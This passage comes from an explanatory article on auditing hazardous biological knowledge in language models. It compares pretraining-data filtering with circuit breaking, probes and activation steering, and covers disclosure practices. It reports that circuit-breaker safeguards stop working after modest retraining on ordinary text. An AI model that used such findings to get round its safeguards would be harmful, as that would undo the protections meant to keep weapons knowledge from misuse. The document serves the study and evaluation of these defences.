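A milder experiment better distinguishes absent knowledge from hidden knowledge. The researchers continued training the models on ordinary Wikipedia text, which should teach them almost nothing about biological threats. Circuit breaking quickly stopped working and the model's scores on the biothreat questions rose, while the filtered models' scores did not change. We would expect this result if circuit breaking had only suppressed the knowledge and filtering had prevented the model from learning it.

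Resistance to retraining doesn't prove that every fact is absent. The scores average hundreds of questions, and a filter could miss a document containing one important fact. The researchers also note that 300 million tokens is not much in absolute terms, and that anyone who can run 100 training steps could probably run thousands more.

O'Brien and colleagues also had a language model rewrite the biology papers with false information, hoping that training on them would make the filtered models even harder to teach. Instead, it often raised the filtered models' WMDP scores. The researchers suspect that the false papers made the models familiar enough with the subject to exploit weaknesses in the questions. A rise in a WMDP score may therefore reflect familiarity with a topic without correct knowledge of it.

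#### Their value as reference models

O'Brien and colleagues have publicly released models that differ in the real texts they were pretrained on. These help fill a gap in the evidence on unlearning, because most earlier reference models lacked only facts about invented authors. An auditor could run a probe on both a filtered and an unfiltered model. Positive results on the filtered model would help estimate the probe's false alarm rate, and negative results on facts that the unfiltered model can state would help estimate its miss rate.

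The strict filter removed whole documents, so a filtered model may have seen far fewer mentions of some names. A feature that is active only in the unfiltered model might therefore reflect familiarity with a name rather than knowledge of a particular fact. The milder filter might help, because it restores some harmless documents that mention the same terms. The models were also trained separately, so the same direction in activation space may represent different things in each. Methods such as UDS, which insert one model's activations into another, might need some adjustment to work.

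O'Brien and colleagues hope that others will use the models to study what ignorance looks like inside a network. They made a small start by altering the models' activations to draw out correct answers. This worked surprisingly well on the filtered models when they chose from a list of options, but not when each answer was scored alone. The researchers suspect that the altered activations helped the models guess, so an auditor who looked only at multiple-choice results could have mistaken better guessing for recovered knowledge.

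#### When the fact is in the prompt

A model that never learned a fact can still use it when someone supplies it. O'Brien and colleagues tested this with 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers. The filtered models did well when the relevant abstract was in the prompt. Circuit breaking made models worse at using the abstract, but no combination of defences worked when the researchers both retrained the model and supplied the abstract.

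Activations can reflect a fact in the prompt rather than one stored in the weights. If an auditor gives a model an article stating that Volvo Buses makes the B58, a probe may detect the correct maker only because the article named it. A feature for the maker could be active for the same reason, even if the weights contain nothing about the bus. To test stored knowledge, the auditor has to leave the fact out of the prompt and check that the other words don't give it away. The risk is greater for models that search the web, because a search result can add the fact to the prompt even if the auditor left it out.

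#### When filtering leaves a signal

A probe may find a hazard-related signal even after developers filter the training data. *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* (2025) tested Evo2-7B, a model trained on genetic sequences rather than ordinary text. A linear probe on its activations predicted a measure of how harmful viruses are, with a correlation of up to 0.46. The researchers conclude that the model probably acquired harmful knowledge despite the filtering.

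That correlation corresponds to about 21% of the variation, so the signal is real but far from a precise record of each virus. The probe may also have combined general patterns in the sequences to make a prediction that the model had never learned. The prediction could matter for misuse whether or not the model had learned it, but it is weak evidence about whether the model has stored a particular fact.

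### What outsiders can check

None of these studies audits what a model knows about one named hazard. WMDP covers broad topics, Yang and colleagues' study covers kinds of harm, and Bricken and colleagues' classifiers classify prompts. Developers' public decisions about safety can be broader still. O'Brien and colleagues cite Anthropic's decision to apply stricter safeguards to Claude Opus 4 because the company could not rule out that the model would significantly help people with basic scientific training obtain or use weapons of mass destruction. That decision was based on the model's overall usefulness to an attacker and doesn't identify which facts the model knows.

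Secrecy makes more specific claims hard to check. According to *The WMDP Benchmark*, developers' own tests for dangerous abilities were mostly private and covered only a few ways of causing harm. O'Brien and colleagues found in 2025 that several leading developers had mentioned filtering harmful material from their training data, but none had said precisely what or how much they removed, or how they measured success. An outsider therefore can't tell which facts a commercial model is supposed to lack.

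Researchers who publish openly also withhold some material. WMDP keeps its 122 most sensitive questions private, so outsiders can't repeat the comparison that supports the public questions as a proxy. O'Brien and colleagues released their models but not the documents they had filtered out. These precautions are reasonable, because a public audit of one hazard would need a list of the dangerous facts and their correct answers, and an attacker could use its results to choose a model.

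A developer could publish some of the evidence without these risks, such as its methods' miss and false-alarm rates for equally rare but harmless organisms. Outsiders could then judge the methods, even if only a few trusted auditors could see the results for the hazard itself.
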